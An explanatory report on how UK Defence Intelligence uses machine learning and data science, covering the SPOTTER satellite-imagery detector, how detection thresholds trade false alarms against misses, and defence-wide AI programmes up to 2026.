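# UK Defence Intelligence's use of AI and data science in analysis

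## What does Defence Intelligence do, and how is its use of AI known?

Defence Intelligence (DI) is the part of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that collects and assesses intelligence for the armed forces and for government. It works alongside Britain's three better-known agencies: MI5, the domestic security service; MI6, which runs agents abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. DI is interested in machine learning mainly as a way to get through more material than its analysts can read or look at. Machine learning software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of DI's work with it is secret, so it is hard to know how far that work has gone.

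Defence Intelligence (DI) dates from 1964, when the government unified the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and merged the Joint Intelligence Bureau, founded in 1946, with the intelligence branches of the Navy, Army and Air Force. The MOD's *Defence Intelligence* guidance of about 2012, since withdrawn, lists DI's customers at the time. The MOD and the armed forces came first, and used DI's assessments to decide policy, plan equipment and run operations. DI also gave staff and support to the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Committee, and sent assessments to other departments, NATO and the EU. One deputy chief ran analysis, and another senior officer ran collection, mapping and training.

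DI now belongs to Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, and its head, the Chief of Defence Intelligence, also leads a wider structure, the Military Intelligence Services (MIS). The Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up MIS in December 2025 to implement the government's Strategic Defence Review. According to the February 2026 MOD press release *Defence's next top intelligence officer appointed*, the reform put every intelligence unit in defence under one organisation for the first time. MIS combines DI with the intelligence units of the Royal Navy, Army, Royal Air Force, UK Space Command and the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs operations overseas. Its remit covers collection, assessment, targeting and counter-intelligence.

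The two official figures for the size of DI differ. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Intelligence* page on GOV.UK, from Adrian Bird's time as chief, gives around 5,000 staff, two thirds of them from the armed forces and one third civilians, mostly in London, Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Lincolnshire. Bird's successor, Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, took over in July 2026. In his *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* on 20 November, Jones (2026) put the number at nearly 4,000.

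### From a satellite image to an assessment

Suppose the government wants to know whether a foreign air force is moving bombers to a base near its border. The case is invented, as are the uses of software in it, except those DI has confirmed. It involves kinds of intelligence that the Ministry of Defence defines on its *Military Intelligence Services* page.

Collection comes first. The ministry defines imagery intelligence as coming from sensors on the ground, at sea, in the air or in space. It includes still pictures and full-motion video, in visible light, infrared and other bands. Someone has to decide which satellite photographs the base, and how often. Software could help by monitoring open sources for signs of unusual activity and recommending the base for the next satellite pass.

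The raw data then has to be processed before an analyst can use it. Processing corrects the picture for the angle of the sensor, matches it to a place on the map and files it where others can find it. Ordinary software did much of this long before machine learning. A trained model could also do a first sort, for example by setting aside pictures in which cloud hides the runway. Foreign-language documents about the base go through a similar stage, in which machine translation can produce a rough English text in seconds.

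Next, an imagery analyst counts the aircraft, identifies their types and compares the scene with earlier pictures. This step best suits computer vision, the branch of machine learning that interprets images. The National Centre for Geospatial Intelligence (NCGI), the part of DI at RAF Wyton in Cambridgeshire, has worked on computer vision. An object detection model marks each aircraft it finds and attaches a confidence score, so the analyst checks marks instead of starting from an unmarked image. The analyst can see and delete a mark that labels a fuel truck as a bomber, but a bomber missed under a camouflage net is harder to catch because no mark prompts anyone to look there.

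The result is an imagery report, which may be a map or chart, on paper or on screen. The Ministry of Defence also allows for reports as machine-readable data. That format matters because a count could pass into a database, and from there into another program, without anyone reading it. Imagery reports form part of geospatial intelligence, a wider discipline that also uses maps and data on terrain, weather and the sea to show what a place is like and what one could do there.

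To judge why the bombers are there, an all-source analyst compares the imagery report with intercepted signals, reports from human agents and public information. The written judgement might be that the aircraft have probably come for an exercise, though the fuel deliveries look too large for one. The ministry describes all-source assessment as an extra layer of judgement on top of existing analysis, for the most senior customers in government. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post in the Cabinet Office, sets the standards for it. Software could search the files, group reports about the same event or draft a summary. This help is harder to check than help with counting. An analyst can check a count against the picture, but would have to read all the reports to find out that a summary had left out the one that did not fit.

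### Why DI wants automation

Lieutenant General Sir Jim Hockenhull made the fullest public case for machine learning in DI in a speech on 16 September 2021 at DSEI, an arms fair held in London every two years. He was Chief of Defence Intelligence from December 2018 to May 2022, according to The Record's *Britain's next war won't be an away game*. Several trade publications covered the speech, and each reported different parts of it.

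Hockenhull said, in remarks that appear in Monch's *OSINT, AI, Machine Learning*, that intelligence organisations and the people they serve had relied too heavily on a few highly classified reports. Such material made up perhaps a fifth of the information that a chief of intelligence needed, and much of the rest was open or for sale. Commercial satellites, for example, may take less sharp pictures than military ones, but there are more of them and they take more pictures, Hockenhull said in Ripley's *UK to deploy more intelligence personnel to monitor Russia and China*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. Defense News' *British military intel chief has ambitious plans for automation* (2021) reported that Hockenhull also saw the dark web and financial data as rich sources for anyone who could manage the volume.

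Hockenhull said that many analysts "will wince at the idea of even more information and intelligence", and they asked for a way to manage the volume. The case for automation therefore follows from the decision to widen the sources, which increases the number of pictures and posts but not the number of analysts. This is a good argument for software that sorts material, but a weaker one for software that judges it. Unverified public data also raises the question of which sources to trust and how far, as Military Technology (2021) observed, and sorting the data faster does not answer it.

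After leaving DI for Strategic Command, later renamed Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, Hockenhull discussed open sources again in a webinar for the think tank RUSI, *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*. Hockenhull traced the practice to the monitoring of foreign broadcasts in 1941 and argued that technology had changed its volume and pace. By February 2026 Hockenhull commanded Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, and so was above DI in the chain of command.

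Hockenhull was cautious about the technology in his 2021 speech. He deliberately said "automation" because of the hype around what many companies were selling as true artificial intelligence. In the passage that Military Technology printed, he said most of DI's needs called for more mature tools: data science, machine learning and automation. "Real" artificial intelligence would matter later and would bring problems of "exploitability, fragility and ethics". Defense News has the same three words, but a later summary by the organisers, DSEI's *Keynote*, has "explicability" instead of "exploitability". An enemy can trick or attack an exploitable system, whereas nobody can account for the outputs of a system that lacks explicability. The earlier wording is safer because two reports from the time agree on it, and the organisers' summary also has DI investing heavily in "information" where Military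 Technology has "automation".

According to Ripley, Hockenhull said that in 2021 DI was already using image recognition to speed up the analysis of satellite imagery, and machine translation to read foreign-language material quickly. This is direct evidence that DI itself was using AI, but it is a single paraphrased sentence that doesn't name a system or give the scale of use or an error rate. Of defence as a whole, he said that "we talk a good game on artificial intelligence and cloud" but that, with limited exceptions, it had come nowhere near exploiting them.

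Defense News reported that Hockenhull wanted data sets with open interfaces and expected less willingness to buy standalone platforms or custom-built architectures. A system for open-source work would combine tools that DI built itself, specialist software for particular needs and off-the-shelf products. Hockenhull thought annual contracts made that kind of partnership with industry very hard. Under this plan, DI's machine learning would be spread across small purchases and in-house code, which leave less of a public trace than one large named system would.

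The speech dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Hockenhull tied the preference for mature tools to an initial period, and tools that were immature then may well be mature now. The speech explains why DI wanted machine learning and establishes two uses at that date, but it cannot show which tools analysts use in 2026.

In the November 2026 speech, Jones listed "ingenious data scientists" among DI's experts, alongside linguists, imagery analysts, agent handlers and counter-intelligence investigators. This confirms that DI employs data scientists but does not show what they work on, which could be anything from staff dashboards to models that analyse imagery. Jones put support for current operations first among DI's missions. Vigilance, as part of deterring an attack, came second, and Jones described DI's part in it as finding "the signal in the noise". Jones also said that teams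 at Wyton work around the clock to monitor threats and coordinate defence's intelligence response to emerging crises. Those teams have a reason to want fast software, but that is not evidence that they rely on it.

### What the public evidence can prove

DI seldom speaks in public. The news story *Chief of Defence Intelligence comments on threats the UK will face* records the first-ever media briefing at its Cambridgeshire base, held in 2020. Evidence of its use of AI has to be gathered from documents written for other purposes, and these vary considerably in how much they can support.

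A speech by a serving chief can prove that DI does something if the chief names the activity and describes it in the present tense, as Hockenhull did with image recognition. Most statements do not meet this standard because they concern plans. For example, the trade association techUK advertised a *Defence Intelligence Industry Day* at which speakers would cover DI's "likely future intent" in fields including AI and machine learning. This is good evidence that DI wanted companies to offer it such tools, but it does not show that DI bought any.

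The MOD published two policy papers on AI in 2022. The Defence AI Strategy was one, and the other, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, covers the department's ethical approach. Policy papers show what rules the MOD has set and what it hopes to build. They are not evidence that it uses AI, because an organisation can have rules about AI for years without running a model.

DI recruits its civilians through the government's public jobs site, and the adverts can describe its work more openly than speeches do, because applicants have to know what the job involves. An advert proves that DI wanted a skill and was ready to pay for it, but not that anyone took the post. A duty to maintain existing models implies that models exist, which is much more than a duty to explore new techniques implies.

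A contract notice gives the supplier, the date and usually the contract's value. It shows that a department has bought software, which may still fail its trials or go unused. The notice may also name only the MOD as the buyer, without showing whether DI, an Army unit or a laboratory will use the product.

DI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone may ask the Ministry of Defence (MOD) for records about it, but the results depend heavily on knowing what to ask for. The MOD's *Information regarding copies of the presentations delivered* (2019) is a reply to someone who requested the texts of several talks from that year's DSEI and could list them by title, including a DI talk on technological change and threats. A reply can confirm that a document exists, or release it. The Act also has exemptions for national security and defence, and a refusal under either does not indicate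 whether DI uses the technology in question.

What a document can show about DI also depends on whom it is about. Only evidence that names DI, or a part of it such as NCGI, as the user or employer can establish what DI does. Evidence about MOD intelligence work with no named user, such as a contract for a tool that searches intelligence reports, makes it plausible that DI has the tool but does not establish it. MOD-wide policy binds DI as part of the ministry, so it establishes what DI should do.

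The creation of MIS has made the middle category larger. Before December 2025, a reference to military intelligence in connection with the Chief of Defence Intelligence fairly clearly meant DI. The same chief now also leads the intelligence units of the three services, so an announcement that "Military Intelligence Services" has adopted an AI tool could refer to analysts at Wyton or to a naval unit that has never been part of DI.

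## How is machine learning used on imagery at RAF Wyton?

The National Centre for Geospatial Intelligence (NCGI), DI's centre at RAF Wyton, is the UK's national authority for geospatial intelligence. The Ministry of Defence also gives it open-source work, and describes its purpose as helping defence to "understand and plan, target and navigate". During the Cold War, British imagery analysts worked at the Joint Air Reconnaissance Intelligence Centre. It closed in 2013 and its staff moved to a new fusion centre at Wyton, according to *Joint Air Reconnaissance Intelligence Centre (JARIC)*, a history by NCAP, Scotland's archive of aerial photographs. NCGI was formed on 1 December 2019. Colonel Blunt wrote in *The National Centre for Geospatial Intelligence* (2020) that it put DI's specialist geospatial organisations under one dedicated command for the first time, and that the plan was to draw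 them together by placing data at the centre.

### A team to bring computer vision into routine work

The most direct evidence of what NCGI wants from machine learning is a Ministry of Defence job advert, *Analytical Modernisation Team Lead*, which offered £46,040 a year for someone to run a small part of NCGI at Wyton. The advert is undated, but it uses the name Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, so it was written after Strategic Command was renamed.

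The Analytical Modernisation team's job is to make better use of structured data tied to places and to integrate machine learning and computer vision into NCGI's "business-as-usual activities". That wording suggests that computer vision was not yet routine there when the ministry wrote the advert. The team lead would help develop NCGI's own computer vision capability and look for where it could greatly improve the manual search of imagery.

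Much of the remaining work is checking, cleaning and merging records, and automating steps that analysts now do by hand. If an analyst writes "six bombers on the northern apron" in a report, the sentence is useful to a reader, but a program can't easily compare it with last month's. Records that list a type, number, position and time are much easier to reuse, and a detector produces them by default.

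Two methods on the team lead's list depend on such records. In object-based production, analysts keep one lasting record for each thing they care about, such as an airfield or a ship, and attach every new observation to it, whatever its source. A reader can then open the airfield's record instead of searching through years of reports. Activity-based intelligence starts from events. Analysts collect traces of activity across an area, line them up by place and time, and look for patterns that might reveal something nobody had thought to watch, such as fuel lorries repeatedly visiting an apparently disused hangar. Both methods need far more observations than people can type in, which is one reason to use machines to make them.

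Applicants for the post had to show experience of data analysis, including statistics, and knowledge of ways to reduce bias. Programming in Python or R was desirable but not required, as was "awareness" of deep learning and object detection. Someone with those skills could represent the analysts when developers build software, but might not be able to build a model. The duties include advising "contracted development teams", so at least some of the development probably happens outside NCGI.

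The advert shows that NCGI has a team for this work. It doesn't cover how many analysts use a model, which objects the models can find or how often they are wrong. Faster production is only a goal, and a model could meet it while missing more objects than a person would.

Any new tool also has to fit the systems that analysts already use. Many of these belong to PICASSO, the MOD programme that supplies and maintains defence's geospatial systems. The Analytical Modernisation team sits in the office that acts as NCGI's customer for PICASSO. The Ministry of Defence's *IMaGE Client-side Support Contract 2025* (2025) states that the programme covers about 70 systems and services, and that the ministry wanted to move it away from separate sub-programmes. One family of PICASSO projects provides tools for producing imagery intelligence, analysing geospatial data and making maps, according to ADS's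 *CGI to provide ICT to support MoD's PICASSO programme* (2022). Leidos, another supplier, called the programme a collection of legacy systems in a statement that Army Technology reported.

The Ministry of Defence's *Service Management for PICASSO (SM4P)* (2024) put the estimated value of one contract for running PICASSO's IT services at £120 million over three or four years. Neither of the ministry's notices mentions machine learning, so these sums can't be counted as spending on AI. They give an idea of how much older software a detector has to work with.

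### The satellite imagery tool

*The Defence AI Playbook* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's collection of AI cases it had in use or under development, contains the fullest official description of a detector for British analysts. The Defence AI Centre, the MOD's central AI body, was working with partners on this tool for satellite imagery.

The tool uses machine learning to detect objects. It flags images that contain an object of interest or a significant change in an area of interest, and a web page lists the images in order of priority. A detector trained on bombers can flag one in the first image of a base, but it will miss a new fuel store unless it was also trained on fuel stores. Change detection could flag the fuel store, but it needs an earlier image for comparison and can wrongly flag shadows or snow as changes. The analyst remains responsible for interpreting the image.

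Analysts can also use the tool to create training sets, so that developers can improve the model continuously. An advantage is that the people who know the objects best label them in the course of their work. But if analysts mostly open flagged images, they will correct many false alarms and very few misses. The next model may then stop flagging fuel trucks but still miss the kinds of aircraft that the last one missed. To avoid this, somebody has to label images that the model did not flag.

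Secrecy makes development harder. The ministry's developers may not have modern AI tools on the classified or older systems that hold the data, so they may have to build the model on a separate system, perhaps without any real data to train it on. A model trained on commercial images could then be used on images from a different sensor or angle, or of a type of vehicle not in its training data, and its test results on the open system would be a poor guide to its performance on the secret one.

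The Playbook does not name DI or NCGI as the user. Project SPOTTER is a better lead, as it uses computer vision to detect and classify objects "of Defence interest" in satellite imagery so that MOD imagery analysts can decide what to look at first. This closely matches the Playbook's tool, so the two are probably the same project, though the ministry has not said so in either description. SPOTTER is older than the Playbook and appears in a list of AI projects, compiled from a 2019 survey, that the Ministry of Defence (2023) released.

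The most recent official record is the Ministry of Defence's *SPOTTER ML OPS (Data Scientist Team)* (2026), a contract notice dated 26 June. PA Consulting is to supply data scientists from April 2026 to March 2028 for £1,829,160, or about £915,000 a year. "ML ops" means keeping models running once they are built, by releasing new versions, watching for drops in accuracy and retraining. SPOTTER probably has models worth maintaining, since the contract covers two years of this work. It pays for a small team and costs two or three per cent as much per year as the PICASSO service contract.

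That notice describes the users only as "MOD imagery analysts", but an earlier one gives the contract's location as PE28 2EA, which is RAF Wyton's postcode (Ministry of Defence, 2024). Under that contract, the ministry hired Helyx, a British company, in April 2024 to label data and provide data scientists for SPOTTER. The first order was for £124,401.20 and lasted until the end of June, because of a limit on capital spending. The contract was advertised at up to about £1.26 million, and the ministry planned to order the rest if it got approval for the full budget.

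Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, assigns SPOTTER to Defence Intelligence in its list of military AI programmes, last updated in May 2026. It judges that SPOTTER "appears to be in operation at Corsham", a Wiltshire base where the MOD has many of its digital staff. The group also lists a sister project, SQUINTER, which does the same job on synthetic aperture radar images. This radar makes images from the echoes of its own signals, so it works at night and through cloud, but the images look odd to untrained viewers. The list gives no evidence for either entry. The Corsham location does not rule out use at Wyton, since the software could run at one base for analysts at the other.

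The evidence that NCGI uses SPOTTER is strong but circumstantial. NCGI is the national authority for this kind of intelligence and manages the careers of defence's imagery analysts, and the labelling contract has Wyton's postcode. Hockenhull's remark that DI was using image recognition on satellite pictures in 2021 is also consistent with SPOTTER, which existed by 2019. The available evidence includes no official document that names NCGI as SPOTTER's user and no figure for SPOTTER's accuracy.

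There is less evidence that Wyton uses commercial software. Ebbutt (2022), writing for Janes, listed the UK among the users of Preligens, a French company whose software finds and identifies military objects in imagery. Its ROBIN product monitors optical satellite pictures and alerts analysts when it finds a pattern they have asked about. The company's algorithm drew on more than nine million reference images. Ebbutt named the French user, a military intelligence imagery centre that was developing a tool with the company to monitor chosen sites, but did not name the British user, which may not have been NCGI.

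### How object detection works

The first step is to label the images. Satellite pictures are too large for most detectors to process whole, so software cuts them into tiles. People then draw a box round each object of interest and give it a class, such as "bomber" or "fuel truck". Labelling military objects takes an expert, often one with a security clearance. Stotles' *Request for Information (RFI)* reproduces a Defence AI Centre notice that describes labelling in the MOD as often "siloed", with civil servants and contractors doing it for separate business areas at different levels of classification. Two teams could easily label the same type of aircraft without knowing about each other's work.

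Developers keep some of the labelled pictures back for testing. These should come from different places and dates than the training pictures, because a model trained on a picture of an airfield will do misleadingly well on one taken there the next day.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers inside it that determine its output. The model predicts boxes and classes for a tile, and a formula called a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The training program changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process on more tiles. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights and test the model on the pictures they kept back.

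For each object it finds, the finished model gives a box, a class and a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the tile looks more like the labelled examples. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the developers have checked the scores against real results and corrected them. Someone then picks a threshold, and the software shows the analyst only the detections that score above it.

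Testers also need a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Boxes that match exactly score 1. If one then slides sideways by half its width, they share half a box and cover one and a half, so the score falls to a third. Many tests require a score of at least 0.5.

In 2016–17 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research laboratory, put a related problem to the public through a competition with Kaggle, a website for data science contests. The trade site Defence Online reported that the aim was to find ways of helping intelligence analysts evaluate information faster and more accurately. Entrants had to outline ten kinds of feature in satellite images, including buildings, roads, crops, and large and small vehicles. The organisers scored them by the same overlap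 measure, under its other name, the Jaccard index. Small errors in position lower this score much more for small objects than for large ones. If a car is fifteen pixels long and six wide, an outline of the right shape that lies two pixels too far to one side scores only 0.5, while the same error would barely affect the score for a warehouse. The misplaced outline would still be good enough for an analyst who only wants to know whether a vehicle is there.

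The competition dates from when military users were starting to adopt deep learning. In 2017 the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven to detect and label objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Developers today can start from a model already trained on a huge collection of images, so they need fewer labels for each new type of object. Data and older systems have been slower to change. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP, argues that US imagery analysts improved their craft for years without a matching effort to build models and organise data, and treats Maven as the most significant attempt to change this. NCGI's decision to make one team responsible for both data and computer vision looks like a response to a similar problem.

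### False alarms and misses

A detector's effect on an analyst's work depends heavily on how rare the target is. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe SPOTTER or any other real system.

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 image tiles, and 100 of them contain the target. The detector finds 90% of the targets, so it correctly flags 90 tiles and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 tiles, which is 495. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged tiles contain the target.

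A tool can save an analyst a great deal of work even when 85% of its flags are wrong. At half a minute a tile, the analyst would need 83 hours to look at every tile but just under five to look at the flagged ones. About one in six or seven flagged tiles holds a target, compared with one in a hundred in the full set.

The drawback is that an analyst who opens only flagged tiles will never see the 10 missed targets. These are unlikely to be a random tenth of all the targets, because a detector tends to miss what its training images lacked, such as aircraft under netting or in snow. It may well miss the same aircraft again on the next satellite pass.

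Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. The middle row of this table is the case above, and the other two rows show what the same detector might do at a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Targets found | False alarms | Tiles to open | Share of flags that are right | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 99 | 169 | 41% | 30 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% | 10 |
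| Loose | 98 | 1,485 | 1,583 | 6% | 2 |

Going from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 20 more targets but adds 416 tiles to look at, or about 21 per target. Going from the middle threshold to the loose one finds only eight more, at about 125 tiles each. The extra eight hours of looking may be worthwhile for a mobile missile launcher, but probably not for lorries. The choice of threshold is therefore partly a judgement about intelligence priorities, and a data scientist should not make it alone.

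When targets are rarer, a smaller share of flags are correct, even if the detector stays the same. With 10 targets in the 10,000 tiles instead of 100, the detector would find nine and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

Ranking images, as the Playbook's tool does, reduces the problem if analysts eventually work through the whole queue, because they still find the targets that the tool ranked too low, only later. If they run out of time every day, the point where they stop acts as an unplanned threshold.

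Checking for misses is also slow. In the middle case, the detector leaves 9,415 tiles unflagged, with 10 targets among them. An analyst who opened 500 of these tiles at random would more often than not find no targets, and might conclude that the detector had missed nothing.

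## Which defence programmes bring AI to intelligence analysis?

SPOTTER deals only with pictures, but analysts also work with documents, intercepted signals and one another's reports. Most of the AI that the Ministry of Defence has described for this other material comes from defence-wide programmes. The ministry mentions DI by name when describing some of these programmes, and only "analysts" when describing others.

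### The 2022 strategy

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, set out the plan for all of defence. It separated "AI Now", mature methods that need little or no adaptation for military use, from "AI Next", research that might prove useful later. It classed tools for fusing and analysing surveillance data as AI Now. Hockenhull had argued for much the same priorities in DI the year before.

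Two case studies in the strategy concern DI directly. In one, the Military Data Science programme, DI trained personnel in coding and basic data science. Members of the armed forces took postgraduate courses, had expert mentors and got access to data and systems for working on it. They then applied open-source AI algorithms to a wide range of intelligence problems, sometimes during operations. By 2022 DI's use of AI therefore probably went beyond satellite images and translation, although the ministry gave no example of a problem the algorithms helped solve.

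The other case study is SPOTTER. Its contract notices mention only "MOD imagery analysts", but the strategy describes it under the heading "Image Analysis for Defence Intelligence". The strategy credits the work to a Centre for Intelligence Innovation, which designed the software to suit DI's analysts. This shows that SPOTTER was meant for DI, but not that NCGI was the part of DI using it. The same passage confirms that SQUINTER, the sister project for radar images, existed.

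A further case study, on a programme called KILPECK, describes the work of intelligence analysts but does not identify their organisation. KILPECK was setting up a shared place to store and analyse data sets classified from Official to Top Secret. Every record would have a location attached, so that analysts could match unrelated sources by place. They could write their own code or run "notebooks", ready-made procedures written by data scientists. There were 25 notebooks in development. Each piece of code came with a "model card" explaining what it did to the data, and the system kept a record for auditors.

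The cards are a sensible precaution because an analyst who gets a surprising result can use them to check whether the code dropped records, though they don't show whether the records themselves were accurate. KILPECK used activity-based intelligence, one of the methods in the NCGI job advert, so DI is its most likely user, though the Ministry of Defence did not confirm this.

The strategy put nobody in overall charge of AI. Head Office set policy, and the commands and budget holders were to do most of the delivery. Strategic Command, DI's parent at the time, was to make sure that AI worked across land, sea, air, space and cyber operations, and to lead the detailed work of putting the ministry's ethical approach into practice among military users. Neither task required DI to adopt a particular tool. Each command had six months to respond to the strategy, and then had to write an AI plan or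 cover AI in its other plans.

The timetable for cloud computing may have mattered more to DI than any of this, because large models need a lot of computing power and much of DI's data cannot leave classified systems. The ministry already had cloud services for Official-Sensitive material. It promised them for Secret material by the end of 2022 and for anything above Secret by 2024.

### The Defence AI Centre and the policy unit

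Two small bodies coordinated the rest. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which dates from 2018, wrote policy on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) handled research, development and technical questions, and wrote the technical guidance. Both would therefore have had a say in the standards a model had to meet before DI's analysts could rely on it.

The DAIC began work in April 2022. It promotes AI, helps to develop and spread projects, and offers data services, tools and expertise to any part of defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre* page lists Dstl, Defence Digital and the ministry's equipment-buying organisation as the sources of the centre's core team. Defence Digital was then part of Strategic Command, so some of the DAIC's staff had the same parent command as DI. That would have made cooperation easier, but it does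 not show that the two worked together.

By 2026 the ministry was listing the DAIC as the Defence AI and Autonomy Centre, still abbreviated to DAIC. The policy unit's name had previously included "autonomy", so the two may have merged.

### Documents, signals and language models

The Ministry of Defence's Playbook of January 2024 covers the DAIC's work. Besides the tool for satellite images, three cases in the Playbook relate to intelligence analysis. The ministry does not identify DI as the user in any of them.

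The first is a search tool for large collections of documents. The ministry lists intelligence analysis among the fields that need it, because related facts are hard to find across many documents unless the reader already knows what is in them. The tool combines natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles human language, with graphs. In a typical system, software picks out the people, places, companies and equipment in each document. Each becomes a point on the graph, and a line joins two points when a document connects them. Suppose one report says that a haulage firm delivers fuel to a foreign air base, and another, written months later for a different purpose, says that a general's brother owns the firm. A search for the general would not find the first report, but the graph connects him to the air base through his brother and the firm.

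Such a graph can also show false connections. If two men share a name, the software may merge them into one, so that everything known about the first seems to apply to the second. It may also treat one man as three people if his name has three spellings in English. The ministry gives no error rates for the tool. It cites public perception as the obstacle, since it has to weigh possible harms and keep the public's confidence while the technology moves faster than the law.

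In the second case, developers had built a tool to identify radio signals, because military surveillance platforms collect more of them than analysts can process by hand. The tool, based on the idea behind phone apps that recognise songs, isolates a waveform in the recording, compares it with a library of labelled examples and gives the likely source with a measure of confidence. In the bomber case, it might identify the type of radar that an aircraft at the base had switched on.

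The method depends on the library. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will give a new radar the name of an old one. Developers can let the tool answer "unknown" when the match is poor, though this produces more unknowns. The setting matters to DI because a new radar may be the most valuable signal of the year. The Ministry of Defence also cites the difficulty of connecting AI to defence's hundreds of IT systems, each of which requires an investigation and sometimes a lot of money or time.

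The third case is large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The ministry was running a pilot that gave users across defence secure access to cloud-hosted models. It wanted to evaluate the models while keeping its data safe, and to work out guidelines for using them. The obstacle was that nobody understood the risks well. The ministry mentioned information security, intellectual property and damage to its reputation.

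The pilot was open to users across defence, so some of DI's staff may have had access. The Playbook does not give the classification of material that the models could handle, so it is unclear whether those staff could have used them for intelligence. If the models were limited to low classifications, an analyst could have used them to summarise foreign news, but not to compare the news with intercepts.

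The ministry also has no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to check what the AI has produced, according to a Freedom of Information reply. Thomas (2026) reported on the reply in November in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. The reply did not cover intelligence reports, which may come under stricter rules.

### Research on how analysts choose what to read

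Dstl works on problems further from daily use. Alongside the 2022 strategy, it set up an AI research centre for defence with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science. Funding came through the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser, according to Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence*. In August 2025 the institute agreed to a government demand to "step up" its defence work, after employees alleged that the technology secretary had threatened its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025).

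Dstl also shares the cost of research with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of British university science. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* presents an AI project for intelligence analysis as one result. It is called AiTASHA, short for AI Intelligence Triage and Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis. Richard Walters of the Turing Institute leads the project, and the universities of Warwick, Southampton, Cardiff and Heriot-Watt are partners.

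The idea for AiTASHA came from a "sandpit", a week in which about 60 academics, government scientists and others worked on proposals together. Groves (2026), in *Dstl and EPSRC partnership funds AI and doctoral research for defence*, puts its budget at £1.25 million over two years. Warwick Science Park's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* gives the grant as £1 million. Both figures may be right, because EPSRC normally pays 80% of a project's full cost. Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* says the money pays for four postdoctoral researchers.

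According to the University of Warwick, AiTASHA's software is meant to recommend which existing data a person should look at first and which new data would be most worth acquiring. The researchers want it to explain its recommendations and to complement analysts instead of replacing them.

One standard way to make such recommendations is to ask how far each item could change the analyst's mind. The researchers have not said in their announcements that they will use this method, but it shows what the task involves. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the bombers are preparing for an attack and a 70% chance that they have come for an exercise. A new picture of the runway would show bombers in either case, so it would do little to change that estimate. It would be better for the satellite to photograph the weapons store if, for example, the store would be busy in 80% of attack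 preparations but only 10% of exercises. Seeing a busy store would then raise the chance of an attack to 77%, while seeing a quiet one would lower it to 9%.

The calculation works only for possibilities that somebody has listed. If the bombers have come because their home runway is under repair, and nobody has listed that possibility, a report about the repairs gets a low score and stays at the bottom of the ranking. An explanation of the ranking would help here only if it showed the analyst which possibilities the software had included.

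AiTASHA is the project closest to the everyday problem Hockenhull described, which is that analysts have too much to read. Its partners' announcements describe the project's aims but report no results. They refer to government defence and national security partners without mentioning DI.

### The change of pace in 2026

On 10 June 2026 the Defence Secretary, the head of the armed forces and three other senior leaders sent everyone in defence a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). They asked staff to give up "scepticism and occasional use of AI" and make AI part of their daily work, a much less cautious approach than that of the 2024 pilot.

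The most important aim for intelligence analysts is to make frontier models, the most capable on the market, available "as soon as possible across all classifications". Evidently they were not yet available at every level. At Secret and above, a general-purpose model could read the intercepts, agent reports and imagery reports that all-source analysts compare. The leaders also planned to speed up work on a "data mesh", which lets people find and use data that stays with its owners, and to buy AI without tying the ministry to one supplier. Because many of the best models are American, the leaders would work with the US government on access.

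The same day, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said in his *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (Knighton, 2026) that AI was making the Military Intelligence Services more effective and cutting identification and response times "from weeks to hours". This is the strongest recent statement that British military intelligence uses AI, because it comes from the head of the armed forces and describes current use. But he did not say which tool did this, what it identified or how many cases he meant, and the Military Intelligence Services cover more than Defence Intelligence. He also said that AI projects across defence, including this one, "remain small scale and to some extent experimental".

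### Taskforce RAID and intelligence fusion

Knighton announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), which reports directly to him. It can recruit outside the standard process and spend without several layers of approval. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page gives its budget as £100 million, less than the £120 million estimated for a single contract to run PICASSO's IT services. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) puts military AI funding in the government's Defence Investment Plan at £5 billion or more, so the taskforce's budget is equal to at most 2% of that funding.

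The taskforce started with four problems, listing "machine-augmented intelligence fusion" first. The others were understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning and controlling swarms of drones. Knighton said that "we should be doing this already", and that current methods of processing intelligence took too many people and could not handle the amount of information or work at the speed needed.

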